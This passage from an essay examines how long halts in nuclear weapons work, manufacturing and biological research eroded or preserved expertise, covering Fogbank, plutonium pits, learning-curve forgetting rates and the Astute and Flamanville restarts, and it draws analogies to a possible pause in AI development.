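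*How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, from the Institute for Advanced Study, describes a meeting between the laboratory directors and officials who wanted a permanent end to testing. The meeting went badly until one director offered to keep the weapons reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as before. The stewardship programme began with a budget of $4.5 billion a year, which later grew to more than $8 billion. Livermore got the world's most powerful laser, and other laboratories got large experimental machines. The halt ended tests and most new design work, but the laboratories kept their staff and computers and had more money than ever.

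Even so, the anthropologist Laura McNamara, who did fieldwork at Los Alamos after testing ended, found designers and engineers who worried that vital skills were disappearing as their colleagues retired. Each year the laboratories had to certify that seven types of weapon still worked, and fewer and fewer of the people signing off had ever seen one explode. Congress was worried too, and in 1997 and 1998 it told a panel under a retired admiral, H. G. Chiles, to draw up a plan for recruiting and keeping experts. The panel, the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), warned that the workforce was ageing and that the government needed to replace it while there was still somebody to learn from.

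Later assessments differ. A panel on the state of the stockpile (2001), led by the former Livermore director John Foster, told the Senate of "deep morale and personnel problems". In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged that the contractors running the laboratories and plants had generally effective methods for recruiting and keeping people with critical skills. Both may have been right, since an organization can recruit and keep skilled people even when morale is low.

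The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought that by 2011 morale at Los Alamos was worse than at any time since the laboratory opened. *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011) reports that he attributed this to policy decisions and the way the laboratory was run. In a 2005 essay, *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns*, he had also traced part of the decline to a time well before the halt. The first generation of designers invented whole types of weapon, but their successors spent their careers on ever smaller refinements. If he is right, the end of testing sped up a loss that was already under way, and a simple comparison of the laboratories before and after 1992 would attribute too much of that loss to the halt.

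Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to the uninvention argument in a 2007 study of the laboratory. MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated on designers, but Sims found that the knowledge was spread across many specialties, so no single retirement or group of retirements could remove it. Some of it had been lost. For example, designers and engineers had fallen out of the habit of working together on a new weapon, but they relearned how to do it when the laboratory took up a new design project. The halt had also created skills that had barely existed before. One or two engineers had once been enough to monitor the condition of old weapons, and by 2000 about fifteen were doing it.

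This is good evidence that a halt changes a laboratory's skills as well as reducing them, but weaker evidence that the skills gained make up for those lost. Knowing how an old weapon ages helps keep it in service, but designing a new one takes different judgement. Similarly, an AI company that spent a long pause serving old models would probably become very good at running and monitoring them, which would help only modestly with training the next one.

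Sims's study also came only fifteen years after the last test, when many veterans were still at work and could help with the relearning. A designer who was 35 when testing stopped turned 65 in 2022, so by the previous section's arithmetic, the laboratories have only recently lost most of the people with direct experience. The generation those people trained is now in charge, and the second half of MacKenzie and Spinardi's two-generation period has barely begun.

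A return to nuclear testing would show how much of the skill has survived. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume tests on an "equal basis" with other nuclear powers. But Liang (2026) reports in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* that an official memo from February 2026 left the next steps undecided.

### Fogbank

The factories provide better evidence than the laboratories because some of them actually closed and had to start again. The best-documented case is Fogbank, a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. The government ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled everything except a small pilot plant.

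In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the laboratories and plants, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build the new factory early, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile it would practise in the pilot plant and look for a substitute that was easier to make. None of this went as intended. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the money went to other weapons, and resumed on a smaller scale than planned. NNSA had dropped the substitute at the outset because it could not yet prove with computer models that it would work, the Navy preferred the original, and the agency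 was confident that it could make Fogbank again. NNSA's review of an earlier refurbishment listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among the assumptions that often prove wrong.

The factory opened about a year late, around March 2006. A year later, the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. The production problems cost $22 million, and developing a substitute after all cost $23 million. The remaining $24 million went on keeping Pantex, the assembly plant in Texas, on standby for a year, which included keeping its technicians in practice. This is a rare figure for the cost of preserving an idle team. The overrun came to about 2 percent of what NNSA expected the W76 programme to cost.

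People disagree about what Fogbank proves. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe. It said that closing the factory had forced it to start from nothing, that retirements had only made the job harder, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. The Center, which favours arms reductions, read GAO's findings as evidence of bad management rather than lost expertise. According to *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, another critical group, advocates of new warheads had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue that the old ones could not be maintained, although the job needed only some emphasis.

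GAO's dates partly support the critics. The factory opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the programme's delay. NNSA announced that it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008, roughly two years after the factory opened, and it had originally allowed two years for relearning. On this reading, recovering the lost skill took about as long as the planners had expected, and the factory's late opening caused the programme's delay.

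The building was late partly because its schedule had no slack and because NNSA, at a late stage, ordered the contractor to meet stricter nuclear safety rules, which meant adding equipment that could withstand earthquakes and bad weather. The manager of the W76 programme also had no authority over the construction. Another kind of lost skill also contributed, because Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for thirty years and the people in charge were out of practice at building one. The contractor also underestimated how long it would take to train and certify the staff. Lost skill and the lack of a building are therefore harder to separate as causes than either side suggests.

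"Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in Los Alamos's own journal, reported that the old process had depended on an impurity, which the new process removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, just as scientists copied the short wire in the TEA laser without understanding why it was short. Perfect records would not have helped much, and a retired worker could not have explained the impurity's role, because nobody knew about it. Continuing production in the same way with the same materials could have kept the process working.

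That is worrying for AI training code, which may also work for reasons its programmers never noticed. An old program might depend on a quirk of a particular chip or of a software library that no longer exists. Engineers can preserve software exactly, though, if they think to save the whole environment it ran in.

After Fogbank, Y-12 also had to relearn how to make a special alloy. In November 2026 the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the plant could produce the alloy again, after relying on old supplies for two decades. Before NNSA gave its approval, experts from Livermore and Los Alamos, who could still tell good material from bad, examined both the process and the product.

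### Plutonium pits since 1989

Restarting production of plutonium pits, the central cores of nuclear weapons, is extremely expensive, while restarting Fogbank was fairly cheap. The United States made pits in quantity at Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado, until 1989, when production stopped after federal agents raided the site over environmental crimes and never resumed there.

Los Alamos, which is mainly a research laboratory, took over pit production on a small scale. It delivered its first certified pit in 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats stopped, and made about thirty over the next few years. The United States could make pits again, but only in small numbers, and it has spent most of the time since then trying to regain the ability to make many.

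Since 2018 the plan has been to make 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. The law required Los Alamos to produce at least 10 in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the laboratory had met the requirement, an NNSA spokesman said the answer was classified. In 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that production there had "ramped up rapidly", in testimony quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a local organization that opposes the expansion. A memo from February calls for the laboratory to make 60 a year by the end of 2028, twice the earlier target.

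Savannah River is much further behind. GAO's February 2026 review of NNSA's major projects put the expected completion date at September 2035 and the cost at more than $22 billion, according to Liang's *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings* (2026). The 2027 budget request contained a provisional figure of $25 billion. In May, Liang reports, the head of NNSA told senators that the timeline and budget were "not acceptable". In October, NNSA set an official baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). If the 2035 date holds, the full replacement for Rocky Flats will open 46 years after Rocky Flats closed.

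The record shows that management, purchasing and construction problems contributed to those 46 years, so it does not support treating them as the time it takes to recover a lost craft. GAO attributes delays at Los Alamos to managers putting the first pit for a new warhead ahead of installing equipment, and to trouble buying gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle radioactive material. At Savannah River the main obstacle is completing an enormous building. In 2024 a judge ruled that NNSA had not properly studied the environmental effects of the two-site plan, which led to a new study and another round of public hearings. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) found that NNSA had no comprehensive schedule or cost estimate for the whole effort, and GAO was still waiting for a full estimate in April 2026.

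Projects unrelated to pits provide a rough comparison. NNSA's main new uranium building at Y-12 is about six years late and will cost $7.45 billion instead of $4.73 billion. A lithium plant at the same site is also about six years late, and its cost has risen from an early estimate of at most $1.5 billion to $6 billion. Lost knowledge of one craft cannot be the main reason such different projects are all late. A general loss of experience at building nuclear factories might be, and GAO had already seen signs of that at the Fogbank plant.

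The need for new pits is also in dispute. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to fix a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. For many years the government could do without a large plant because it had thousands of old pits. A country in urgent need would have moved faster, and might also have accepted the safety standards of the 1950s. Part of the delay comes from following rules that Rocky Flats should have followed.

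For AI, the difficulty of restarting would therefore depend heavily on the form of the halt. A pause that left data centres standing would spare developers from rebuilding facilities, the slow and costly part of restarting pit production. If governments dismantled the data centres and chip factories, as some advocates want, the restart would look more like Savannah River. Outside observers would then find it very hard to tell how much of the delay came from people who had left.

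### Iraq after 1991

Unlike the American halts, Iraq's was neither voluntary nor well funded. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and destroyed or removed much of the equipment, while sanctions made it hard to buy more. When American forces invaded in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched for what was left. Charles Duelfer, who led the group in its final phase, published its findings in 2004. The Duelfer report concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the programme in 1991 and that its intellectual capital had decayed in the years that followed.

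The decay happened even though the government had tried to prevent it. It forbade scientists from the old programme to leave their jobs or the country. From about 1992 it moved many of them to related work in the state's military industries, and in the late 1990s it gave them large pay rises and put money into university research. Saddam ordered officials to hide documents. The survey group also found that two scientists had kept papers and equipment on their own initiative, expecting to need them again, and that one of them had buried his in the garden.

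Iraq used almost every remedy one might propose for AI researchers during a long pause: retention pay, work in related fields, new students and an archive. Duelfer's group thought that some of these measures helped, and that work in military industries had kept part of the old knowledge alive, but these measures did not replace the programme. But Iraq was poor and isolated for most of those twelve years, its scientists worked under a frightening regime, and it had never built a bomb. The programme also never restarted, so nobody measured how much skill remained. "Decayed" is the judgement of investigators who interviewed the scientists and inspected their workplaces.

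Outsiders had also misread what Iraq was doing with its experts. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies cited efforts to rebuild Iraq's cadre of weapons personnel as part of their evidence that the nuclear programme was starting again. A government that keeps its old teams together in case a halt ends can look much like one that is breaking the halt. A country that kept its best AI researchers in one building during a pause would face the same suspicion, whatever they were doing.

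### Does killing scientists destroy what they know?

Israel has tried to remove knowledge more brutally, by killing scientists. Several Iranian nuclear scientists died in attacks between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work. In June 2025, Israel killed at least 14 more scientists while it and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

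Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that month that losing the whole group at once had set Iran back by "quite a number of years". He thought it would be almost impossible for Iran to build weapons from whatever had survived the bombing. His argument depends on the loss of the whole group, because colleagues can take over from one scientist who dies, but nobody may be able to reconstruct what a whole team knew together. He also expected the killings to frighten others and make them hesitate if asked to join a future programme.

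Most of the outside analysts who spoke to the agency disagreed. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who specialises in nuclear proliferation, said that the blueprints would still be around and that the next generation of PhD students could work things out. David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy knowledge Iran had built over decades. The argument was still going on in 2026.

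Fitzpatrick's confidence in blueprints and students fits the Nth Country Experiment better than the Soviet bomb project, whose builders had the American design and still had to repeat the work. Zarka's claim assumes that the 14 people killed had knowledge that nobody else in Iran had. By contrast, Sims found that knowledge at Los Alamos was spread across many specialties, and a programme as old as Iran's has had decades to train deputies. Iran also kept expanding its nuclear work after the earlier killings, although those attacks killed one person at a time.

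The deaths differ from anything a pause in AI would cause, because researchers who changed careers during a pause could still train successors and answer questions, at least for as long as they remembered the work. Fear may be the longer-lasting effect in Iran because it keeps newcomers away, and over a long halt that may do more damage than losing a few senior people. Even a long delay would not settle the dispute, because the same war that killed the scientists also wrecked the sites where they worked.

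## How fast manufacturers forget, and what restarting costs

When a weapons programme restarts late, it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from lost skill. The loss is easier to measure in factories that make the same product hundreds of times and record the labour spent on each one. If the hours per unit fall as the workforce gains experience and rise again after a slack period, the rise gives some idea of how much skill the factory lost.

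Published estimates of how fast manufacturers forget vary widely. One study found that shipyards lost nearly all their experience within a year, but a later study of the same shipyards found that they may have lost none.

### Adding forgetting to the learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that factories needed less labour per aircraft as their total output grew. Each doubling of total output cut the labour for one aircraft by about 20 percent. If the first took 100,000 hours, the second would take 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. Economists call this pattern the learning curve and write it as

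L = A × E⁻ᵇ

L is the hours of labour the current aircraft needs, and A is the hours the first one took. E is the factory's experience, which in Wright's version is the number of aircraft so far, including the current one. The exponent b sets the speed of learning, and a value of about 0.32 gives Wright's 20 percent.

On this curve a factory never gets worse. An aircraft from ten years ago counts for as much as one from last month, even if everyone who worked on it has left. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed the definition of experience so that it could shrink:

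Eₜ₊₁ = δ × Eₜ + qₜ

Here Eₜ is the factory's experience at the start of month t, and qₜ is the number of units it finishes in that month. The factory keeps a share δ (delta) of its old experience from one month to the next and loses the rest, so the depreciation rate is 1 − δ. If δ is 1, no experience is lost, and experience is again the total number of units made.

Differences in the monthly rate of forgetting compound quickly. Suppose a shipyard closes with experience worth 100 ships. If it loses 25 percent of its remaining experience each month, it has 75 ships' worth left after one month, 56 after two and about 3 after a year. If it loses 5 percent a month, it still has about 54 after a year.

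Productivity falls less steeply than experience. On Wright's curve, a yard that has lost half its experience needs a quarter more labour per ship. The yard with 54 percent of its experience left would need about 22 percent more labour per ship than before it closed, and the yard with 3 percent left would need about three times as much as before.

The equation also applies to a factory that slows down without closing. At a steady rate of output, experience settles at q divided by 1 − δ, where monthly gains equal monthly losses. A plant that loses 4 percent of its experience a month and builds three aircraft a month settles at experience worth 75 aircraft. If it builds only three a year, it settles at about 6. If AI skills behave at all similarly, the small training runs that MIRI's draft treaty allows would preserve some experience, but much less than the leading laboratories have now.

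### Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple tested their equation on the production of Liberty ships, a type of standard cargo vessel built during the Second World War. American yards built more than 2,700 of them, often with workers who had never built a ship. The researchers used monthly output and labour figures from 16 yards to find the value of δ that fitted best. They concluded that the yards lost roughly 15 to 25 percent of their experience every month. At the upper end of that range, a yard would keep only the 3 percent in the example above.

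When the researchers added figures on hiring and departures, they found that the loss was not explained by workers leaving and taking their skills with them. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive than the first ones had, so some knowledge had evidently reached them from elsewhere. Once a yard was in production, it no longer seemed to benefit from what other yards were learning.

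The economist Peter Thompson went back to the yards' original records in the National Archives. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), he found that the estimated speed of learning changed once he accounted for the equipment the yards had bought. Some of the apparent gain in productivity had also come from lowering quality. Hours saved by welding less carefully, for example, would look like gains from experience on a learning curve.

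Thompson (2007) re-estimated the rate of forgetting in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* His estimates were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate might well be zero. His records let him control for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a different kind of ship will need more hours even if nobody has forgotten anything, and a model that treats all ships as alike will count those extra hours as forgetting.

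kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who gives Thompson's rate as 3 to 6 percent a month and says that an idle shipyard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6 percent. At 3 percent the yard would still have more than two thirds.

### The Lockheed L-1011

The best-known peacetime estimate of how fast manufacturers forget comes from the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that lost Lockheed several billion dollars. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, in a market so unstable that yearly output ranged from 4 to 42. The company gave the economist Lanier Benkard its labour records for almost every plane.

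For the first five years the L-1011 followed the learning curve closely. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Orders then collapsed in a recession. When orders recovered and Lockheed raised production again, the hours per aircraft rose to a second peak with the 181st, in March 1980. On Wright's curve, that aircraft should have taken some of the fewest hours so far.

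In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard first fitted an ordinary learning curve, which assumes no forgetting, to Lockheed's labour hours. It left nearly half of the variation unexplained. Adding one parameter for forgetting reduced the unexplained share to less than a tenth. His preferred estimate is that Lockheed kept 96 percent of its experience from month to month, or 61 percent over a year.

Lockheed's contract with its machinists' union may have made forgetting worse. During layoffs, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could in turn displace people below them. The company also had to fill vacancies internally where it could, even if that meant retraining people. One opening could set off as many as ten moves. A worker could therefore stay with the company through a slump and still end up a beginner in a new job.

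Benkard also measured how much experience carried over to a different product. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, which the same workers built in the same plants. About 70 percent of the experience transferred, and the first of the new aircraft needed about 25 percent more labour than another aircraft of the old type would have. Benkard treats 70 percent as an upper limit on what would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

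### Was it forgetting at all?

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, think he overestimated the effect and argue that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Two of them had worked in the 1980s for McDonnell Douglas, which made a direct competitor to the L-1011, and they had detailed cost figures for another of its aircraft, the MD-80. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how they added causes of disruption that earlier studies had left out, including strikes and parts shortages. The shortages became worse when airlines asked for parts from unfinished aircraft to repair their own. With these disruptions included, their model matched the MD-80's costs closely, even while production was rising, without assuming any forgetting.

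Their case is weaker for the L-1011. They had no figures on Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a stand-in measure, which reduced the role they found for forgetting but did not eliminate it.

The two sides are hard to separate because, as Benkard points out, when output is smooth, a factory that learns at 20 percent and forgets nothing looks almost the same as one that learns at 25 percent and forgets 5 percent. Forgetting only becomes visible when production swings up and down, which is also when a factory is hiring in a hurry, running short of parts and changing what it makes. A restart will be slow either way, but the cause matters for planning one, because retention pay would do nothing about a shortage of parts or chips.

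| Product | Experience lost per month | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 15 to 25 percent | 3 to 14 percent |
| Liberty ships, 2007 re-analysis | 3 to 6 percent, possibly zero | 48 to 69 percent, possibly all |
| L-1011 airliner | 4 percent | 61 percent |

The later, better-controlled studies suggest that manufacturers lose at most a few percent of their knowledge a month. The 25 percent figure is probably too high, since Thompson studied the same ships with better records. His work gives no firm lower limit.

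All of these rates also come from factories that were still operating. Lockheed never built fewer than four L-1011s in a year, so Benkard's 96 percent comes from a slump followed by a recovery, not a shutdown. Using such a rate to calculate the effect of a five-year AI pause assumes that the field would keep losing experience at the same rate long after the period the data cover. The loss might slow down, because the people who are going to leave do so early, or speed up once the last experienced people retire.

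### Where the experience was held

Strikes are a useful comparison with layoffs because production stops but the workforce usually comes back. Kleiner and his colleagues found that costs at both aircraft companies rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal. Managers and supervisors had filled in on the production line, which kept them in practice. The workers may have lost a little skill, but the organization remained intact.

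This suggests that a short halt would do little damage to an AI company if everyone stayed on the payroll and returned to the same job. It is weaker evidence about a five-year halt, after which many would not return.

Individuals also forget some kinds of work faster than others. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), Charles Bailey taught 35 paid volunteers to take apart and reassemble a mechanical device, then had them repeat the task up to 114 days later. They forgot more if they had learned more and if more time had passed. Forgetting could be considerable for procedures, such as operating a computer, but negligible for tasks that depend on continuous control, such as riding a bicycle.

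Polanyi's example of tacit knowledge is therefore the sort of skill people keep best. People forget procedures faster, but procedures are also easier to write down. A returning AI engineer might have to look up every command but still recognise on sight a training run that is going wrong, although nobody has tested how long that kind of judgement lasts.

Knowledge built into equipment or systems seems to last longer than knowledge held by people. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* found that each year suppliers lost a little over 16 percent of their quality gains from experience and 13 percent of their gains from deliberate improvement projects. They lost less when the knowledge was part of their technology than when it depended on routines or staff. Both yearly rates are far lower than any of the positive estimates for ships or aircraft.

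In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2013), Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson studied a car assembly plant where defects fell steeply during the first weeks of production. The plant had systems for recording defects and fixing their causes. When a second shift started, its workers did not have to repeat the whole learning process. The economists concluded that most of the knowledge the plant had gained was no longer in its workers, even though workers had found the problems.

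Benkard noted that forgetting had so far been found in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which rely heavily on labour and have high turnover. Whether AI development resembles these industries or the car plant depends on the task. A bug fixed in the training code stays fixed, as in the car plant, but knowing which experiments are worth the computing time is closer to a craft.

### Aircraft lines that reopened

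Complete stops followed by a restart are rarer than slumps. RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces, studied them at the end of the Cold War, when the Pentagon was cancelling programmes and wondered whether it could revive them in an emergency. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) calculated how much time and money is saved by restarting an old production line instead of developing a new system. It also proposed criteria for choosing which systems to restart, and considered alternatives such as building extra units in advance or keeping a line running at a very low rate.

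The C-5, a giant military transport aircraft, shows how well a restart can go. Lockheed delivered the last of the original series in 1973. In 1982 the Air Force ordered 50 more of an improved version, and the first arrived in early 1986, little more than three years after the order and more than twelve years after the last delivery. But Lockheed's factory in Georgia had kept operating throughout the gap, building smaller transports, and was already making new wings for the old C-5s when the order came.

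Restarting production of the F-22 fighter looked much less attractive. Before the line closed, the Air Force asked RAND to compare the costs of different ways of shutting it down and the effects on the companies involved. Lockheed Martin delivered the last aircraft in 2012. Five years later, the Air Force told Congress that 194 more would cost about $50 billion, including $9.9 billion in start-up costs. Lost skill would account for only part of that sum, because suppliers had moved on to other work and some of the electronics were obsolete. The Air Force decided not to restart production.

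Keeping the tools makes a restart cheaper, but the tools for a large aircraft fill warehouses. In a study of the C-17, another military transport, RAND warned that storage can be expensive and may not be worthwhile if production is unlikely to resume. AI companies would have an easier decision about their code and records, which take up very little room, than about their data centres, which are their equivalent of the expensive tools.

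### A submarine after a gap

Britain's Astute-class submarine programme is the standard example of letting a design team sit idle for too long. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness, in north-west England, started building the last of four Vanguard-class missile submarines in 1993 and did not start the next submarine, *Astute*, until January 2001. The end of the Cold War had cut the yard's workforce from roughly 14,000 around 1990 to fewer than 6,000 by the middle of the decade.

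Welders and fitters worked on the last Vanguard submarine until the late 1990s, but its designers had finished most of their work years earlier. The designers were the first to leave, and the new project needed them before anyone else. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article (2012), skills in design, engineering, construction, testing and management all "atrophy over time" unless somebody deliberately preserves them.

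The government signed the contract in 1997 and expected the first boat in 2005. By 2002 the project was in serious trouble, and early the next year the Ministry of Defence agreed to pay about £430 million more, while the builder, BAE Systems, absorbed £250 million. By late 2009 the programme was 57 months late, and the forecast cost of the first three boats had risen by 53 percent, to £3.9 billion. The first boat, *Astute*, entered service in August 2010.

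Part of the rescue came from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing and building submarines through the same lean years. It sent experienced designers and managers to Barrow. They helped the yard use its new computer design software, and one of them took charge of the project. Britain could buy this help because a close ally had not stopped. A worldwide halt of AI development would leave no equivalent of Electric Boat, unless some country had cheated. If only a few countries paused, their companies could recover much faster by hiring from the others.

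In *Learning from Experience*, a study for the Ministry of Defence, Schank, Lacroix and colleagues (2011) concluded that both the ministry and industry had greatly underestimated the effect of the gap. They found that another cause was the ministry handing over responsibilities it used to keep, without either side understanding what that would involve. The ministry had given the original contract to GEC-Marconi, an electronics company that had only recently bought the yard and had never been in charge of designing a submarine. The loss of skill therefore coincided with a change of management and an unfamiliar way of designing.

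Later boats were also slow to build, so the gap may not explain every delay. *Astute* entered service less than ten years after work on it began, but *Agamemnon*, the sixth of the class, took more than twelve, entering service in 2025. By then the yard had been building this type of submarine for two decades, so lack of practice cannot explain the delay, but competition for workers with Britain's next missile submarines might.

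### Flamanville

France built most of its nuclear power stations quickly in the 1970s and 1980s and then needed no more. It started building its last reactor of that era in 1991. Construction of the next, the third reactor at Flamanville in Normandy, began in December 2007. It was an EPR, a new and very large design by French and German companies.

The state-controlled utility EDF first planned to start the reactor in 2012, according to *Note à l'attention des membres de l'Office* (2019) by OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The reactor first supplied power to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. *La filière EPR* (2020), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, put the construction cost at €12.4 billion, 3.3 times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation.

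In 2019 the government asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong. His report listed a general loss of skills after several other causes, including an unrealistic first estimate, weak project management, changing regulations and poor relations with contractors. In reply to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the government singled out welding as the trade where the loss of skills had caused many of the difficulties. It also said EDF had begun pouring concrete before the design studies were far enough along, and then had to change plans and redo work.

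The Flamanville welds show how hard it is to isolate the effect of lost skills, even in a single trade. Inspectors found defects in pipes that carry steam out of the reactor building, and repairing them added years to the project. *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, a report by the parliamentary office OPECST, attributes the defects only partly to lost industrial skills. EDF set an unusually strict standard for these pipes but failed to pass it on properly to the companies doing the work. A more experienced client might have known to check, so EDF's managers may have lost skills too.

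EDF operated dozens of reactors throughout the gap, and its staff were among the most experienced in the world at keeping old plants running. That experience evidently did not keep the industry in practice at building new ones. The company in the five-year AI example would be in much the same position.

According to World Nuclear News' *Minister calls for EDF to revive French nuclear industry*, the finance minister gave EDF one month to produce a plan to address the skills shortage and other problems. EDF announced a €100 million programme, and the industry later opened a welding school near Flamanville. But training a good nuclear welder takes years. When corrosion forced EDF to repair several of its older reactors in 2022, it brought in about 100 welders from the United States and Canada through the American company Westinghouse.

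China provides a rough control. Two reactors of the same design were under construction by 2010 at Taishan, in southern China, with French companies as partners. China was also building many other reactors, and crews moved from one to the next. The first Taishan reactor started commercial operation in December 2018, after about nine years, roughly twice as long as planned. Flamanville took seventeen years to reach the grid. It seems reasonable to attribute Taishan's overrun mainly to a difficult new design, and some of the additional delay in France to the long gap. How much is unclear, because the two countries also differ in regulation, wages and management, and Taishan's builders could learn from early mistakes at Flamanville.

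### From repeated work to research

Lockheed could measure forgetting because it knew what the next L-1011 would look like and how many hours the previous one had taken. A research laboratory has no such baseline. If a laboratory takes eighteen months to find a better training method after a halt, nobody can say whether it would have taken twelve without the halt, or would have found a different method. Counting papers or experiments would not help much, because one good idea can be worth more than a hundred routine results.

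The factory estimates are most relevant to the repetitive parts of AI development. Engineers repeatedly clean data, replace failed chips and restart interrupted training runs, and a company could in principle plot the hours these tasks take against experience. For this work, a loss of a few percent a month after people leave is a plausible starting estimate, and good software might lower it.

Even repeated work changes quickly in AI. If only 70 percent of Lockheed's experience carried over between two versions of one airliner, the share that carries over between two generations of AI models could be even lower. This makes a pause less harmful, because some of the experience that fades would soon have been out of date anyway. But people also get practice at adapting when they move from one generation to the next, and a long pause would interrupt that practice.

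The restarts suggest that returning to an old design is much easier than starting a new one. The C-5 returned with modest changes and did well, while *Astute* and Flamanville were new designs and went badly. New designs often run late even without a gap, as Taishan did, so three or four cases cannot show how much harm the gap did. Still, they suggest that a laboratory resuming after several years should first repeat a training run it had already completed. It could then compare the result with its old records to find out what it had forgotten before committing a large budget to something new.

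## Research fields stopped by law or decree

Governments have stopped whole fields of research, and scientists have occasionally halted their own. These halts lasted from seven months to sixteen years. The effect of the longer ones is hard to isolate, because the people affected by the bans often also suffered war, purges or mob violence.

### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some of them worried about what they might create. In July 1974 a group convened by the biochemist Paul Berg published an open letter asking colleagues to stop until the hazards had been assessed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, reports that the request covered only two types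 of experiment. One added new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to self-copying pieces of DNA, and the other combined such pieces with DNA from animal viruses.

Scientists everywhere complied, although many had protested. The pause lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) dates the conference to 24–27 February 1975. The participants narrowed the ban and let much of the work resume with safety precautions. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976, and by 1978 its scientists and their partners had bacteria making human insulin. There is little sign that the pause did lasting damage to the field's skills.

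Seven months is much shorter than a doctorate or a typical grant, and almost all other work in molecular biology was still allowed. A biologist who couldn't do one experiment could do a similar one at the same bench, with the same colleagues.

The second pause, on experiments often called gain-of-function research, was longer. In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later made exceptions for ten of them.

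The two best-known influenza projects, in Wisconsin and Rotterdam, did not get approval under the new rules until 2018, so they were on hold for longer than the official pause. Their leaders, Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, were still there to continue them. Both ran laboratories that did plenty of other influenza research, which the pause did not affect. A count of junior staff who left would be hard to interpret, because young virologists change laboratories every few years anyway.

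An AI pause would resemble these two cases if it forbade one line of work, such as automated AI research, and left the rest of the field open. A halt to all frontier training would leave researchers much less to do.

### Stem cells: a limit on federal money

The best-measured case is a restriction on federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal grants for this research, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. The limits lasted until March 2009.

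In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated how the policy affected American research. They took 16 papers that an NIH report had listed as central to the field in June 2001 and traced every later paper that cited them. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and faced no restrictions. They used the American share of follow-up work on RNA interference to estimate what the American share in stem cells would have been without the policy.

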